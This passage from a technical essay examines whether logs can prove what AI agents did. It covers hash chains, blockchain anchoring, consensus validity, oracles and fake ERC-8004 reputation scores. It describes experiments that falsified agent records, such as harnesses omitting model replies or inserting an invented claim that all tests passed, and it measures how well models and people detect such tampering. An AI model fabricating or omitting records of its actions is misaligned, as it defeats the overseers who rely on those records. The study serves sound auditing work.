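There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, which has no successor to expose a change. The Merkle layer caught these because it had already sealed that entry's digest in a batch.

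The fork row matters most for a dispute. The injected edits must have left the later hashes unchanged, or the chain would not have caught them. An intruder who controlled A's server would recompute those hashes and create a fork, which the chain and the tree did not detect until the verifier compared the log with a root stored outside the server. The percentages follow more or less from the design, and each comes from ten positions in a single run. They confirm that the software works as intended, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would fail.

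The full system adds little delay. The median event took about 48 microseconds with every layer switched on, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. In a replay of 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. When an epoch closes, preparing and signing the blockchain transaction takes about 30 milliseconds, but a production system could do this in the background.

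Structured fields also made the log easier to search. When the team looked for a particular guardrail check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured fields returned only the correct one. This advantage comes from the fields, not from cryptography. The team wrote both the planted failures and the queries itself.

### What an anchor costs and what happens before it

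Ethereum, the public blockchain that the design targets, charges for computation in units called gas, whose price varies with demand. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 91,800 units of gas per anchor over 100 transactions on a test network. They projected that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain and $2.30 on a layer-2 chain, which processes transactions separately and settles them in bulk on the main chain.

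The first figure assumes a gas price of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and $2,500 per ether. On 6 December 2026 the price ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) showed 0.36 gwei and $1,578. At those prices, the same thousand anchors would cost about $52 on the main chain. A firm with a modest volume of orders could afford that, at least until fees rise again.

Smaller batches cost more but shorten the time entries wait for a published root. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. Batches of 10 take 10 seconds each, but anchoring them costs $22.95 on layer 2 or $68,850 on the main chain at the projected prices. Batches of 1,000 take about 17 minutes each. A purchasing agent may produce events much more slowly. If A's agent produces 100 entries in a working day, a batch of 100 takes all day to fill, so A should also anchor at set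 time intervals, even when a batch is not full.

The window also grows when the blockchain is unavailable, because the agent keeps acting. An operator might also delay an anchor on purpose to see how a deal turns out before committing to a version of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that outsiders monitor whether anchors arrive regularly, but this safeguard depends on someone doing the monitoring.

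### The Schneier–Kelsey boundary

Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt a limit that Schneier and Kelsey stated for their own logs. If an intruder gains full control of the computer at time $t_c$, the cryptography can protect only entries written before $t_c$. The intruder can falsify later entries as they are written.

Say A's recorder anchors at 9:00, an intruder takes over at 9:10, and the next anchor is due at 9:20. Entries up to 9:00 are safe because a published root covers them. Entries from 9:00 to 9:10 were genuine when A's harness wrote them, but the intruder can still replace them unless a copy exists elsewhere. Entries written after 9:10 may be fabricated, and the 9:20 anchor will preserve fabricated entries as securely as genuine ones. The log doesn't show $t_c$, the time of the takeover, so an investigator has to work it out from other evidence.

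A replicated log shortens the middle period to the time the nodes need to commit an entry, because B, C and D then hold copies that the intruder on A can't reach. It doesn't change the last period.

The boundary assumes an honest operator and an intruder who arrives later. In the dispute over 450 surplus parts, the suspect is A, which controlled its harness from the start. No entry therefore predates $t_c$, and the log gives no assurance that any of A's entries was true when written. Integrity still helps, because A had to commit to its account early, perhaps before it knew which number would help it.

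### A root is not a copy of the data

A 32-byte root can confirm an entry that someone produces, but nobody can reconstruct the entry from it. If A's disk fails and no other copy exists, the anchor shows that A committed to some log, and the contents are lost. A could also claim a disk failure when the contents are embarrassing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the parties need a separate arrangement for storing and disclosing payloads, which the anchor doesn't provide. (Data protection law may even require A to delete some of them.)

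A digest may not hide a short entry. Anyone who has the digest of "ordered 50" and knows the format can hash "ordered 1", "ordered 2" and so on until one matches. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing prevents this, but someone has to keep the string too.

Some designs store the log entries themselves in the ledger. *Secure and Transparent Audit Logs with BlockAudit* (Ahmad, Saad and Mohaisen, 2019) describes a system that replicates a business application's audit log among peers, using its own blockchain based on PBFT. The paper considers two attackers: an insider with full privileges on the database server and a remote attacker who exploits a flaw in the database software. Either one could change the data and the local log together, but not the copies on the other peers. If one peer loses its copy, the others still have the entries, whereas an anchor alone can't recover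 them. The drawback is that every peer stores the whole log and may be able to read it.

BlockA2A, the framework by Zou and colleagues, lies somewhere in between. Its ledger layer anchors each task's records through Merkle proofs. Another layer holds the access rules in smart contracts, which are programs that all of a blockchain's nodes run. This lets the system revoke a compromised agent's permissions. A monitoring component watches events on the chain, flags agents that misbehave and can stop a task. In the team's experiments, most of the critical security operations took less than a second.

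Anchoring alone can't reconcile inconsistencies between the agents' logs, although Zou and colleagues also write that the ledger layer does this. If A anchors "50" and B anchors "500", both inclusion proofs are valid, and D has two contradictory accounts. It helps that neither account can change, but D must decide between them on other grounds.

### Whether the firms need a blockchain

Arguably, none of this requires a blockchain. Once a day, A could sign the root of its log and email it to B, C and D. If any of them kept the email, A couldn't rewrite that day's entries unnoticed. Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, similarly provides digest files that customers can use to check their logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this check relies on Amazon, so it fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

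If the firms don't want to rely on each other's mailboxes, they can use a timestamping authority, a service that receives a digest and returns a signed statement of when the digest arrived. The authority never sees the entries. It could backdate a statement if it colluded with A, but if the firms always used two authorities, A would have to corrupt both.

The operator of a transparency log, such as those used in Certificate Transparency, publishes root hashes and proves that entries are included and that each new root extends the old one. The operator could still show two parties different versions of the log, and they would find out only when they compared roots.

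| Method | What a verifier relies on | What the parties must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key, or a recipient who kept the digest | Whose key counts |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's honesty about dates | Which authority |
| Transparency log | The operator, and somebody who compares its roots | Which log |
| Anchor on a public blockchain | The chain staying available and final | Which contract and sender belong to the recorder |
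| Consensus among the firms | At most f Byzantine nodes | Members, rules and software |

Bindschaedler and colleagues see an advantage in a public blockchain because the parties don't have to agree on an intermediary in advance. That advantage seems real but narrow. By their own account, the recorder must announce which contract and sender address it uses, or A could anchor two different logs under two addresses and later reveal the more convenient one. The parties also need the storage arrangement. Two firms that already have a supply contract could name a timestamping authority in one more clause. The team didn't build a version with signed digests or timestamps, so the paper has no experimental comparison that could settle the matter.

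Integrity alone is therefore a weak reason to run a consensus protocol. Consensus helps when several of the firms write to the log and act on what they read there. A transparency log lets B and C discover afterwards that they saw different versions, while a quorum prevents this before either of them ships anything. Consensus also makes an entry final as soon as the nodes commit it, and leaves each firm with a copy. If A's agent rarely deals with anyone but B, daily signed digests would be nearly as good and take much less work.

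If the four firms also publish the root of their shared log on a public blockchain, even all four together can't rewrite anything from before the last anchor. An insurer or a tax office might care about that, although the firms may not.

### Logs that have to last for decades

All of these methods assume that nobody can find collisions in the hash function or forge signatures. If the parts from B go into aircraft, the firms may want to keep the log for thirty years, and a cryptographic algorithm can fail in that time.

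In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are not publishing their methods. They say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers as well as classical ones. NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards and urges organisations to adopt them faster. The US National Security Agency and two other agencies stated that the discoveries don't present an "immediate and widespread threat".

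None of these statements names a broken algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's technical advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many current signatures use, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger curves and long RSA keys. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a system used by some privacy applications (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. Those wallets sign with another 256-bit curve, so its assessment is some evidence against the broadest version of Valsorda's inference. According to Basis Desk, the warning also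 concerns certain rollups, a common type of layer-2 chain, so a firm that anchors on a rollup should check what that rollup depends on.

The consequences differ for a log's hashes and its signatures. Hash chains, Merkle trees and their roots need only a secure hash function. The joint statement doesn't mention hash functions, and the advisory passages Valsorda quotes cover key exchange, signatures and certificates. So there is no public sign that SHA-256 has become weaker, though the companies' silence doesn't prove that it is safe.

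Signatures look more exposed, because someone in 2040 might be able to work out private keys from the public keys of 2026. They could then sign "ordered 500" with A's old key and add three commit votes for position 812. A judge who had only this file couldn't tell it from a genuine one, and A could dismiss a genuine signature as a forgery. Signed votes therefore remain good evidence for years only if something else shows that they existed before forgery became possible. An anchor that covers the votes as well as the entries can show this, because it dates them through a hash.

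NIST had set limits for these older methods before the December news. Its October 2026 transition report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), and NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A log that has to last until 2056 will still be needed after both dates.

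Re-timestamping, which Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described in 1993, deals with this problem. Before the old algorithm fails, the firms collect the old signatures and timestamps, hash them, and have an authority timestamp the result with a stronger algorithm. If they do this in 2027, a judge in 2040 can reason that the old signatures existed when nobody could forge them, and so must be genuine. If the hash function itself is in danger, the old digests will soon no longer identify the original entries, so the firms must also rehash those entries with a new function, which they can't do if they kept only the roots.

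A signature has to be renewed before anyone can forge it, and outsiders may not know when forgery became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery timelines, and someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier without telling anyone. A late renewal proves only that the signature existed by the time of the renewal, when it may already have been forged. The firms therefore have good reason to renew their signatures now, even though officials see no immediate threat. Encrypted entries are harder to protect, because anyone who copied them before a change of algorithm may be able to read them later, and timestamps can't prevent that.

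Moving to newer algorithms once may not be enough. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No production system was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. For the four firms, this means choosing ledger software that lets them replace the hash function and the signature scheme, and keeping the original entries so that they can renew the evidence more than once.

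## Validity: what consensus checks before it accepts an entry

The four nodes could agree by writing "ordered 1" at every position, whatever the agents did, but the log would be useless. A consensus protocol therefore also needs a validity property, a rule about which entries the nodes may commit.

### Weak, strong and external validity

Take a single position in the log. Every node proposes an entry for it, and the protocol selects one. The literature contains many validity properties, and these are the most relevant here:

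- Weak validity: if all nodes are correct and propose the same entry, they commit that entry.
- Strong validity: if all correct nodes propose the same entry, they commit that entry, whatever the Byzantine nodes propose.
- External validity: correct nodes commit only entries that pass a test which every node can compute.

Suppose A's node is Byzantine, and B's, C's and D's nodes all propose "ordered 50". Strong validity requires B's, C's and D's nodes to commit "ordered 50". Weak validity applies only when no node is Byzantine, so it would allow them to commit anything.

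In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) worked out which rules of this kind a deterministic protocol can achieve under the usual timing assumption, that messages eventually start to arrive on time. They treat a validity property as a function that takes a list of the correct nodes and their proposals and returns the set of entries the nodes may commit.

With n ≤ 3f nodes, only trivial properties are achievable. A property is trivial if it allows some particular entry in every situation, so the nodes could commit that entry without exchanging messages. With n > 3f, a property is achievable exactly when it meets Civit and colleagues' similarity condition. Two situations are similar if they share at least one correct node and every shared node proposes the same entry in both. The condition requires that, for any n − f proposals, a program can find an entry that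 the property allows in all similar situations. The nodes may have to decide from n − f proposals because up to f nodes may never answer.

The condition rules out some guarantees the firms might reasonably want, such as that every committed entry comes from a correct node. Suppose B's, C's and D's nodes propose three different entries while A's node is silent. A's node may only be slow, in which case one of the other three could be Byzantine. Any entry the nodes choose might be the Byzantine node's, so no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a correct node proposed it. Randomised protocols help only partly, as Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020) show for networks with no limit on delays in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*. By their bound, four nodes, one of them Byzantine, can guarantee at most a two-thirds chance of committing a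 correct node's proposal.

These properties relate the committed entry to the nodes' proposals, which may all repeat one client's mistake. If B's, C's and D's nodes all received "ordered 50" from A's harness and proposed it, strong validity requires them to commit it even though the agent ordered 500.

External validity concerns the content of an entry, so it looks more promising. Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, introduced it because earlier protocols for choosing among many values could settle on one that was illegal for the application. Each node proposes a value $v$ together with a proof $\pi$, and a correct node may decide on the pair only if

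$$Q(v, \pi) = \text{true},$$

where $Q$ is a test that the application sets and that every node knows and can compute quickly. The proof is typically a digital signature. In the firms' log, $v$ is "ordered 50" and $\pi$ is A's signature. Cachin and colleagues note that the chosen value may come from a corrupted party, as long as the correct ones can verify its proof. PBFT and HotStuff also provide external validity if each node applies the test to every proposed value, as Cachin, Mićić and colleagues (2021) explain in *Quick Order Fairness*.

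### What a node can test

Everything depends on what the firms put into $Q$. They could include quite a lot:

| Test | What a node needs for it |
|---|---|
| A's signature is valid | A's public key |
| The entry has the right format | The format rules |
| The order keeps A within its monthly budget | The amounts in the new entry and in earlier ones |
| The supplier is on A's approved list | The list, as the log records it |
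| A manager approved the order | The manager's public key and a signed approval |

A node can run all of these using the entry, the earlier log and a fixed set of rules. Every correct node must get the same result, so $Q$ can't include a query to B's stock system, whose answer might change between one node's query and the next. No node can compute from the entry and the log alone whether B set aside 500 units, whether an email left A's server or whether C's truck arrived.

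A policy test therefore applies to the logged arguments, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose the firms cap A's orders at 100 units and A orders 500. The accurate entry, "ordered 500", fails the test, but a false entry, "ordered 50", passes, which gives someone at A a reason to write 50. Rejecting the accurate entry wouldn't stop the order either, because A's harness has already sent the order to B by the time it writes the entry. The cap limits what A can order only if B's agent waits for a committed entry and takes the quantity from that entry.

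### The argument from two histories

The general reason why a node can't test an entry's accuracy takes two premises:

1. A correct node decides whether to accept an entry from its starting state and the messages it receives.
2. There are two possible histories, one in which the agent did what the entry states and one in which it didn't, that deliver the same messages to every correct node.

The correct nodes therefore accept the entry in both histories or in neither. If they accept it, an auditor can't tell from their acceptance which history took place.

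In symbols, let $h_i(E)$ be everything that node $i$ starts with and receives in history $E$. Let $E^+$ be the history in which the agent ordered 50, and $E^-$ the one in which it ordered 500. Then

$$h_i(E^+) = h_i(E^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{accept}_i(E^+) = \mathrm{accept}_i(E^-).$$

Computer scientists have used arguments of this form, including the one about Lieutenant 1, for decades. Under the standard definition, which Goren and colleagues restate, two histories are indistinguishable to a node if the node goes through the same sequence of internal states in both. A deterministic node therefore acts identically in both. A node that makes random choices might act differently, so Goren and colleagues compare the whole tree of states the node could pass through, with the probability of each branch. If the trees match, the node accepts the entry with the same probability in both histories,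 so randomness doesn't help it detect the lie.

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) prove three theorems that support the same point about voting. They study systems in which nodes vote on a proposed change, such as giving a software account more access. A change is semantically valid if it meets the application's real requirement, which the nodes may be unable to compute. For the firms' log, that requirement would be that the entry is accurate. He and Yu distinguish semantic validity from conventional external validity, which in their model requires only that a certificate, a set of at least q signed endorsements, be well formed.

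By Theorem 5.1, a protocol can work exactly as designed and still certify an invalid change. In the run used to prove this, no node is Byzantine, but somebody proposes an invalid change and q nodes mistakenly endorse it. Each of them signs only once, so the signatures form a proper certificate. Any consensus protocol that accepts proper certificates will then commit the change, and all correct nodes will agree on it. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

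Theorem 5.2 covers every rule that depends only on who signed and how they voted. If such a rule ever accepts a change, there is some set of signed votes that it accepts. Those same votes could be cast whether the change is valid or invalid, and the rule gives the same result in both cases. If nothing limits how the voters' errors coincide, they might cast exactly these votes whenever a certain invalid change comes up, and the rule would then accept it with probability one. Requiring all four votes instead of three would not remove the problem.

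Theorem 5.4 shows that no protocol can guarantee semantic validity from such votes alone. Any protocol must accept some set of votes, but the same votes can accompany an invalid change, so it would accept that too. A protocol therefore needs at least one further assumption. He and Yu list a deterministic test that always gives the right answer, a trusted verifier, a limit on how many nodes wrongly endorse the same thing, and independently justified evidence.

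The proofs are short because the set-up already assumes most of what they need. He and Yu assume that the votes come with no sound proof of validity, which is nearly the same as assuming that two histories can deliver the same messages. The theorems therefore don't independently support that premise. They are more useful as a list of ways to avoid their conclusions, since anyone who claims that a log guarantees accuracy should be able to name the extra assumption behind the claim. Whether the premise holds depends on the kind of action recorded in the entry.

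### Where the premises fail

Some nodes have evidence besides the messages. If B's node compared the entry with B's order book, it would find 500 and vote against "ordered 50". But C's and D's nodes can't repeat this check, so it can't be part of $Q$. Even if B's node votes against the entry, the votes of A, C and D are enough to commit it.

The firms could instead change $Q$ so that an entry about an order needs signatures from both the buyer and the seller. All four nodes can verify both signatures, so A could no longer get "ordered 50" accepted unless B signed it too. This improvement comes from B's independent record of the order. The nodes still cannot check the quantity themselves, and they would accept a false figure that A and B had agreed on.

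The premise about two histories fails when the entry is itself the act. Suppose the log also keeps balances of a token that exists only on the ledger, and the nodes commit "A pays B 500 tokens" at position 830. Every correct node then subtracts 500 from A's balance and adds 500 to B's. Because a balance is just the sum of the entries, the nodes can't commit this entry without the payment happening, and they can check exactly whether A has 500 tokens to spend. *Active External Calls for Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies* (2023) makes the same distinction between pure cryptocurrency transfers, which need no centralised trust, and contracts that depend on an outside price or have to unlock a door, which do. Even a token payment proves only that somebody with A's key made it. The log doesn't show whether a manager wanted the payment or whether B had any parts to sell.

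The firms can extend this category by contract. They could agree that an order exists only once the nodes have committed it, and that the quantity in the entry is binding. "Ordered 50" would then be an order for 50 units by definition, and B would have no claim to payment for the other 450. B's agent would have to wait for the log before acting, and trade would stop whenever the log was down. These drawbacks may be acceptable, because the dispute over position 812 could hardly arise. The method suits acts that consist of a statement, such as orders, approvals and promises, but not deliveries, because recording a delivery doesn't make it happen.

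The premise also fails when a message could not exist unless the act had occurred. If the entry is "B accepted the order" and carries B's signature on an acceptance, someone with B's key signed an acceptance. Physical events rarely leave such exact traces, but the firms can sometimes create them. B could put a long random code inside each crate and log the code's digest beforehand. When A's warehouse opens the crate, it submits the code, and every node hashes it and compares the result with the digest. Nobody could have guessed the code, so someone who knew it must have revealed it. But B also knew the code and could have leaked it without shipping anything. The code makes a false "delivered" entry harder to produce, but how much harder depends on who else could have obtained it.

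### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers ran into the same difficulty when they wanted smart contracts to respond to outside events. They call it the oracle problem, after oracles, the services that bring outside data onto a blockchain. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on blockchain governance, compares oracles to sense organs that connect the chain to the outside world.

*A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) emphasises that an oracle relays data and is usually not its source. An application that depends on one can therefore fail in two ways, according to *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022). The oracle may correctly relay data that was already wrong, or it may corrupt correct data, through a fault or on purpose. In the firms' log, A's harness acts as an oracle, and it failed in the second way: the tool call contained the correct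 figure of 500, but the harness wrote 50.

Some designs make the relay more reliable. *Blockchain-based Smart Contracts* (2017) describes Town Crier, which fetches data from websites over encrypted connections and passes it to a contract. The contract's users then depend on Town Crier's server and the website, rather than on a party with a stake in the outcome. This may work well for stock prices, since many people would notice a wrong price on a well-known website, but it doesn't help with the number of units A's agent ordered, because nobody publishes that number.

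Another common answer is to ask several reporters and take the majority. Suppose three reporters each make a mistake in 5% of cases, independently of one another. At least two of them are wrong together in only about 0.7% of cases:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007.$$

But if all three read the same stock system and it is wrong in 5% of cases, the majority is too. Bribery can also make reporters fail together. So polling replaces the assumption that one reporter is right with the assumption that most reporters are not wrong in the same way. The two-histories argument still applies, because all the reporters could send the same messages whether or not the event happened.

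The new assumption is often much better than the old one, and it's probably good enough for a public event such as an election result. But a private order has few witnesses. A and B know the quantity first-hand, and both have money at stake. C knows how many units it carried, which is useful but might reflect a mistake at B's warehouse. *A Penalty-Aware, Blockchain-based Cloud Monitoring System* (2026) describes an escrow design in which a contract collects statements from the buyer, the seller and a trusted third party, whose statement decides the matter when the other two disagree. The third party still has to find out what happened. Outsiders may also see no reason to help, because an oracle that submits data to a blockchain usually has to pay the transaction fee.

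### Stakes and penalties

The log might not need to rely on the reporters' honesty if they would lose enough money by lying. In a staking system, each participant deposits money and loses some or all of it for breaking a rule, a penalty known as slashing. A might take more care over its entries if it had to deposit $10,000 before its harness could write to the log.

Slashing works well against equivocation because two conflicting votes from A's node in the same round prove that it broke the protocol. Anyone who has both votes can submit them to a smart contract, which checks the signatures and takes the deposit without needing any information about parts or orders.

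A false entry gives the contract nothing comparable. A's harness signed "ordered 50" once and never contradicted it. The contract could penalise A only if the nodes could establish that the real number was 500, and in that case they could have rejected the entry. Somebody outside the protocol therefore has to judge. If a panel votes and the system fines the minority, each voter gains by predicting how the others will vote. That usually favours the truth when it is obvious, but much less when hardly anyone can check it.

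The weakness shows up in the size of the deposit. Let $G$ be what a firm gains from a lie, $S$ the deposit it would lose, and $p$ the probability that the judge catches the lie. If the firm keeps its gain either way and cares only about money, lying is unprofitable when

$$pS > G.$$

At $20 a part, the 450 surplus units are worth $9,000. A deposit of $10,000 is enough if the judge always catches the lie. If the judge catches one lie in five, the deposit has to exceed $45,000. A judge can also mistake an honest report for a lie, and the firm then loses more if its deposit is larger.

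Stakes can therefore make existing evidence more effective, but they don't produce new evidence. If B keeps good records, $p$ is high and a modest deposit is enough. If the only record is the one A's harness wrote, $p$ is close to zero and no practical deposit is large enough. A deposit also does little about honest bugs, such as a harness that copies the wrong field, beyond giving A a reason to test its software.

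### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard to help agents from different organisations find one another and decide whom to trust. The standard went live on Ethereum's main chain on 29 January 2026, and it is a large public experiment in what happens when a blockchain accepts statements about agents without a way to check them. It defines three registries: an identity registry that gives each agent a number and a pointer to a file describing it, a reputation registry that stores clients' scores, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

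The first draft of the ERC-8004 standard left users to check that an agent's web domain matches its registration, to avoid involving an oracle network. According to a later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, the standard can ensure that a description file belongs to a registered agent, but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The drafts also leave penalties to separate validation protocols. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant argued that a single built-in deposit scheme would be too restrictive for the many ways people use agents.

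*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all identity and reputation records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. Anyone can register an agent, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) observes that a registry entry is "only as meaningful as the cost of creating one". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises a second measurement that also found many registrations and little activity.

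The reputation registry's contract effectively applies an external validity test. It checks that a reviewer is not the agent's registered owner or operator and that the score is a number within a very wide range, but it doesn't check that the reviewer ever used the agent. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of the feedback came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base might have paid without saying so in their feedback, and found that only 6.2% had made any transfer of the kind that such payments use.

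Faking a reputation costs very little. One additional top score lifts the median agent's average to 90 out of 100, and it costs an attacker about a quarter of a cent on Base or five and a half cents on Ethereum. Lowering a reputation is just as easy. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 scores with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Using the median for the summary would stop this attack, but it wouldn't stop someone from posting many false scores from many wallets.

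That appears to be happening already. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from a common source, and these made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' scores, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback. A shared source of funds is only a clue, since unrelated people can get their first coins from the same place, but many of the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. So far there is little to steal, since the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments.

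Consensus did not fail here. The nodes of all three chains can agree on every score and preserve it unaltered. But they receive the same kind of message whether a score comes from a satisfied customer or from the agent's owner using a second wallet. The validation registry was meant to supply stronger evidence, but Xiong and colleagues did not find it in use on any of the three main chains. The four firms have one advantage, because they know who their members are and nobody can join under a thousand names. But A's unsupported entry about its own order has the same weakness as an unsupported score.

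Xiong and colleagues recommend that each piece of feedback refer to a settled payment or an attested task, and that influencing a score cost more as the score controls more money. The contract could verify a payment, because a token payment is itself a ledger transaction. However, an agent's owner could still pay the agent from a second wallet and then give it positive feedback, at the cost of the fees.

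## Completeness and accuracy: who writes the record

Financial auditors have long worked with books that the audited company writes itself. The international auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies this distinction to agents' logs. Accuracy, as defined for the firms' log, is slightly stricter than occurrence because the entry must also get the details right. The entry "ordered 50" is inaccurate even though A's agent did place an order.

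Integrity, completeness and accuracy can each fail while the other two hold. Suppose A's agent orders 500 units from B on Monday and 20 on Tuesday:

| What A's log contains | Integrity | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ordered 500" and nothing else, from the start | holds | fails | holds |
| "Ordered 50" and "ordered 20", from the start | holds | holds | fails |
| "Ordered 500" and "ordered 20", after A secretly corrected the first from 50 | fails | holds | holds |

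In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues name three ways in which a record can differ from what happened. An omission leaves something out, a rewrite changes something, and a fabrication adds something that never happened. Omissions make the record incomplete, while rewrites and fabrications make it inaccurate.

A log can also mention every action and still lack the details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues measure two things separately, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required fields present for each one. They prove that if the log's format lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, the entry "ordered parts" would be accurate but wouldn't help D in a dispute about quantity.

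### What harnesses leave out

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming. The harness was the only writer in each framework, and they found no record that an outsider could check without trusting it. Thirteen frameworks have nothing close to such a record. The other three keep a log that the harness only adds to, and in one of these the harness also computes a checksum over its own entries. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no record that an outsider could check, and it agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The audit needed public source code, so it doesn't cover closed products.

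The team then tested whether a harness's own hash chain would reveal false records. They added a chain to the record of aider, a programming assistant, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph, which the model never wrote, stating that the model had rerun the tests and that every test passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because it covers whatever the harness writes. A firm that offers such a chain as proof of what its agent did is therefore asking others to trust the firm's own account.

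Records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the released version 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. The model had sent 21 of these alongside other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the team couldn't explain the other two.

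SWE-agent refused nearly all of the missing calls, so they probably changed nothing outside the harness. Whether the log is incomplete depends on its stated scope. A log of executed actions may have lost little, but a log that also covers the model's proposed calls has lost 9% of its content. Refused calls could matter in a dispute. If A's harness had refused a call for 500 units and accepted a later one for 50, the refused call would show that the model had misread the manager's request.

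The team found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, and nothing in those records distinguished them from the rest.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

An experienced auditor might spot a false record by reading it closely. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records from fourteen small programming tasks and changed one thing in each copy. To avoid clumsy changes, they revised the script that made them until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably tell the altered copy from the original. Shown the two side by side, it picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Three models and twenty people then read one record at a time and judged whether someone had altered it.

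| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but flagged two in five clean records. Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate is high if tampering is rare. If one in a hundred records were altered, fewer than one in ten of the records Claude flagged would be altered.

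Omissions are especially hard to detect because a clean omission leaves nothing that conflicts with the rest of the record, as a fabrication can. When the team asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected the honest records more often than the incomplete ones. Claude caught the invented paragraph all 14 times, since the record contained no output from the test run that the paragraph described.

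The models correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of cases, but they overestimated the support for their evidence. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and mark whether anything beyond the agent's own narration supported them. The models marked 87% to 96% of their quotations as supported, while a mechanical check found support for 41% to 69%. Most of that support was tool output that the harness itself had recorded.

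A stronger model might catch more of the small inconsistencies that an alteration leaves. But neither it nor a ledger node could recover an order that left no trace in the record, because the record would be identical if the order had never happened.

### A second writer at two boundaries

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, however it keeps its record. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at each of these points, outside the harness. On the model side, a proxy stores every request the harness sends and every reply it receives. On the environment side, another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Together, these recorders form a second writer, which keeps a separate record of the same run.

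A script then compares the two records. Anything found only in the outside record is an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record is a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison is mechanical, apart from a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

In A's case, the proxy would have a record of the tool call for 500 units. The script would report that call as missing from A's record and "ordered 50" as having no source. But the script looks for exact copies of text, and "ordered 50" is a summary, so the firms would have to adapt the script to compare fields such as the supplier, the part and the quantity.

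In the cleanest test, the team fixed all the rules before 84 new runs with three harnesses. The script found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for additions and changes flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Its check for omissions flagged 15, all of which were missing calls that SWE-agent had dropped. When the team compared 199 unaltered records with the outside record of a different task, the script flagged every one, so it wasn't passing unaltered records merely because its rules were loose.

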